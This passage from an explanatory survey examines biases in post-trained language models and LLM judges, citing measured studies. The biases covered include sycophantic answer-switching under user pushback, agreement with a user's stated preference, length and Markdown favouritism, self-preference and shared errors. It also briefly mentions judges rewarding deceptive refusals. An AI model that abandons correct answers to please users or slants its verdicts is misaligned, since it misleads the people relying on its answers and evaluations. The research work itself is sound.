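*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. After the model gave the correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from mild to forceful, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

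OLMo 3 gave in to objections 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR changed the rate little. In the official checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, the rate instead fell slightly at DPO. The two models had trained on different kinds of preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Tülu 3's pairs came from a wide pool of models, and a GPT model chose the better answers. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's pairs with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled Tülu 3's rate.

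One convincing experiment used the same OLMo 3 prompts and answers twice. The trained model switched 35% of the time when Qwen3 32B's answers were labeled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two teachers.

The data does not look sycophantic. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contain a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gives in. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. This complicates Shapira and colleagues' account, which traces sycophancy to raters who reward agreement. Their formula for optimization could still apply, because DPO's implicit reward may favor giving in on prompts unlike those in the training data. Testing that would require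 measuring the implicit reward on such prompts.

Filtering out the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible didn't help either. The rate stayed about the same, which makes sense, since about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy for the preferred and rejected answers.

Other forms of agreement appear at other stages. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models about everyday choices with no correct answer, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. In one version, the user also said they had settled on Luna. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the share of "yes" answers:

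| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |

DPO had the largest effect in the 32-billion-parameter model, while most of the increase in the two smaller models came during SFT. The margins of error range from about 5 to 14 points either way, so the smaller changes may be noise. The largest base model already leaned toward the user's choice, so post-training isn't the only source of this bias.

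Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that the assistant Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. A few attention heads carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer. When the researchers replaced the output of the four most influential heads with what those heads produce for the same question without the opinion, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%.

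Seven of the ten most influential opinion heads in the assistant were also in the base model's top ten. The assistant's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers were almost equally strong in both. Instruction tuning seems to have amplified an existing mechanism. This comparison covers a single model, and only the assistant received a chat template, so the format may account for part of the difference.

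When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming another answer, the model relied on a largely different set of heads. Suppressing one set could therefore leave intact the sycophancy that depends on the other.

### Sycophancy in judging

A sycophantic judge could favor answers that agree with the user in the conversation it is grading, or it could side with the person who asks for the verdict.

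Shapira and colleagues' tests are direct evidence that trained reward models sometimes favor agreeable answers. It's less clear how often chat models do so when asked for a written verdict, because the tests didn't include that kind of judge.

The evidence that judges side with the person who asks is more indirect. Parikh asked models whether one option was better, which resembles a pairwise judgment. Saying that the user had settled on an option raised agreement by an average of 24 points across 106 models, and raised it in all but one. Since the questions had no correct answer, this doesn't show that a judge would overlook a factual error to please someone. It is still a good reason to leave any hint about the preferred answer out of a judging prompt.

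Newer models resist some leading questions, but their resistance depends on the wording. When the user ended a statement with "right?", GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often than when asked neutrally, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often, while older models tended to agree slightly more often. The models that most clearly resisted "right?" still agreed with a plainly stated preference at least as often as with the neutral question. Nearly every model also agreed more often when the user wrote "maybe?" than "right?". A test that uses only one phrase could therefore wrongly suggest that a model is no longer sycophantic.

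Parikh didn't use an LLM judge to score the replies, reasoning that the judge would share the trait being measured. Exact matching of "yes" and "no" was enough to score them.

### Length and formatting

Shapira and colleagues' formula applies to any property of an answer, including its length. Suppose a reference model writes answers of 100 and 200 tokens equally often, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the trained model writes the longer answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, and the average length rises from the reference model's 150 tokens to about 198.

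Raters may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful information. But a reward model learns only from the raters' choices, and it can learn to reward length even when the extra text adds nothing. An assistant trained against that model will then write longer answers.

That assistant won't necessarily prefer long answers when it acts as a judge. A judge trained directly on human choices can learn this preference the same way a reward model does. The evidence for ordinary assistants is mixed, and the small models in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* moved in different directions depending on the model family and the question.

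Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on answers paired with longer versions that were meant to add no new facts. He also compared answers in Markdown, with headings and lists, with the same content in plain prose. Each score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other:

| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
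|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges preferred padded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini scores may include some preference for familiar text, but this can't explain Llama's score, which was the highest. All five could recognize when length mattered, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

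Recent judges seem less likely to prefer padded answers than the weaker judges of 2023, which chose them more than 90% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts in 21 judges. However, these tests used different kinds of answers, so they don't measure a trend. Developers may have reduced the bias by correcting win rates for length, treating the shorter of two equally good answers as the better one during training, or telling the judge to ignore length. Stronger models may also be better at detecting when extra text adds nothing. No study here separates these explanations, and Soumik found no prompting strategy that reduced length bias in all the judges.

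Every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for Markdown than for length. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This difference would fit with training having magnified a mild human preference, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were two annotators and no training experiment. Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

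### Self-preference and real quality

A model that chooses its own answer may be biased, or it may have written the better answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, try to separate the two by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{win rate the judge gives itself} - \text{win rate the panel gives it}$$

Qwen2.5 72B, for example, chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, while the panel chose Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Compared with the panel, the judge did not favor its own answers and, if anything, slightly underrated them.

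Post-training didn't generally make self-preference worse. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points for self-preference, while the post-trained assistant version scored 0.2. Larger models also scored closer to zero than smaller ones.

However, these scores can reflect poor judgment as well as bias. A judge that guesses will choose its own answers half the time. If those answers should win only 10% of the time, it gets a self-preference score of 40 points without favoring itself. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model that Chen and colleagues paired with Llama 3.1 70B, scored 41.7. The high scores of small models and base models may therefore largely reflect an inability to tell good answers from bad ones.

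Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid much of this problem by comparing only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 requests from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written both. A selection of the results:

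| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The differences were calculated from unrounded figures. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its verdicts depended mostly on position.

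The quality scores are also imprecise. The two scoring models, GPT-5 and Gemini, differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. If a judge prefers its own answers because they are better in a way the scores don't capture, that reasonable preference will look like self-preference.

### Why a judge might favor its own text

One explanation is self-recognition. As Yang and colleagues note, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models can recognize their own text and tend to prefer it. But recognition alone can't explain the direction of the bias, because nine of the 20 judges marked their own answers down.

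A model gives high probabilities to the kind of text it would write itself. It might rate such familiar text more highly whoever wrote it, so it wouldn't need to know the author. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, which removed much of each model's wording. The self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B's assistant with a humorous style.

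Either recognition or familiarity could explain this result, because rewriting makes text both harder to recognize and less familiar. Rewriting may also have made the answers closer in quality, which would lower the score of a judge that guesses. Some self-preference remained after the rewriting, so wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

Shared training data can make two models write alike and apply similar standards. Chen and colleagues tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting assistants favored their own responses less than the official assistants favored theirs, but both still showed the bias.

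The same process can make a judge favor another model that was trained on the judge's outputs, because that model may write in a way the judge tends to score highly. Li and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). It could easily arise if GPT-4.1 judged Olmo 3 Instruct, whose developers trained it partly on GPT-4.1's answers. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid such leakage by choosing panel members from different families than the models they tested.

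More capable models can still be biased. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research. The models preferred their own output to human work that people had found better, which means superior quality can't explain the preference. But the models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, so they may have missed what made the human work good.

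Reasoning doesn't reliably remove self-preference either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a self-preference of 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary assistant, but another reasoning model built on the same base had 4.8. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% by having judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice.

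### Values from the starting model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model can keep some of that model's values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than the Llama-based models did.

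The language models themselves differed in the same way, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two of them, the researchers used a version of the log-probability ratio behind DPO's implicit reward. If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

For a word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the score is 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but a score of only about 0.000003. The weighting keeps such tokens from dominating the comparison. Among the tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" leaned most toward Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" leaned second most toward Gemma 2 2B, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

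Reward models already in use differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from these two small assistants, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 human and AI preferences, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, the gap mostly disappeared, but only after around 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that much training. Two reward models from another team, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still had a striking gap, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

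The runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they can't show by themselves that pretraining is the source, but the matching pattern in the base models makes it likely. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary judging. Still, a Llama-based judge and a Gemma-based judge trained on the same people's preferences could rank the same two pieces of advice differently when a user asks whether to turn down a promotion to stay near family.

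### When judge and judged share mistakes

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Imagine that a model answers yes-or-no questions and a judge works out each answer for itself before accepting or rejecting the model's. Both are right 80% of the time. How much the judge's approval tells us depends on how often they are wrong on the same question:

| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
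|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

As a judge's errors overlap more with those of the model it evaluates, the judge accepts more of the model's answers, but its approval is weaker evidence that they are correct. If the errors are identical, approval adds nothing to what we already knew about the model. Someone who saw only the rising agreement rate would conclude that approval had become stronger evidence.

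Models can share errors because they train on much of the same web text and because developers often tune them on answers from the same few commercial models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much worse at finding the error in pairs of its own answers than in pairs written by GPT-4o. The judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning gave top marks to the same deceptive refusals that gpt-oss-120b did. Choosing a judge from another company may reduce the overlap, but it can't guarantee independence when the companies don't disclose where their training data came from.

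Studies of bias face the same difficulty when they use language models as the standard. If those models all share a preference with the judge under test, the study will count that preference as quality and fail to detect it. Chen and colleagues checked their panel of three models against people on 100 pairs, and the panel agreed with the people on 74. Yang and colleagues compared their equal-quality pairs with groupings by three human experts, using cases chosen to be difficult, and found 79.8% agreement.
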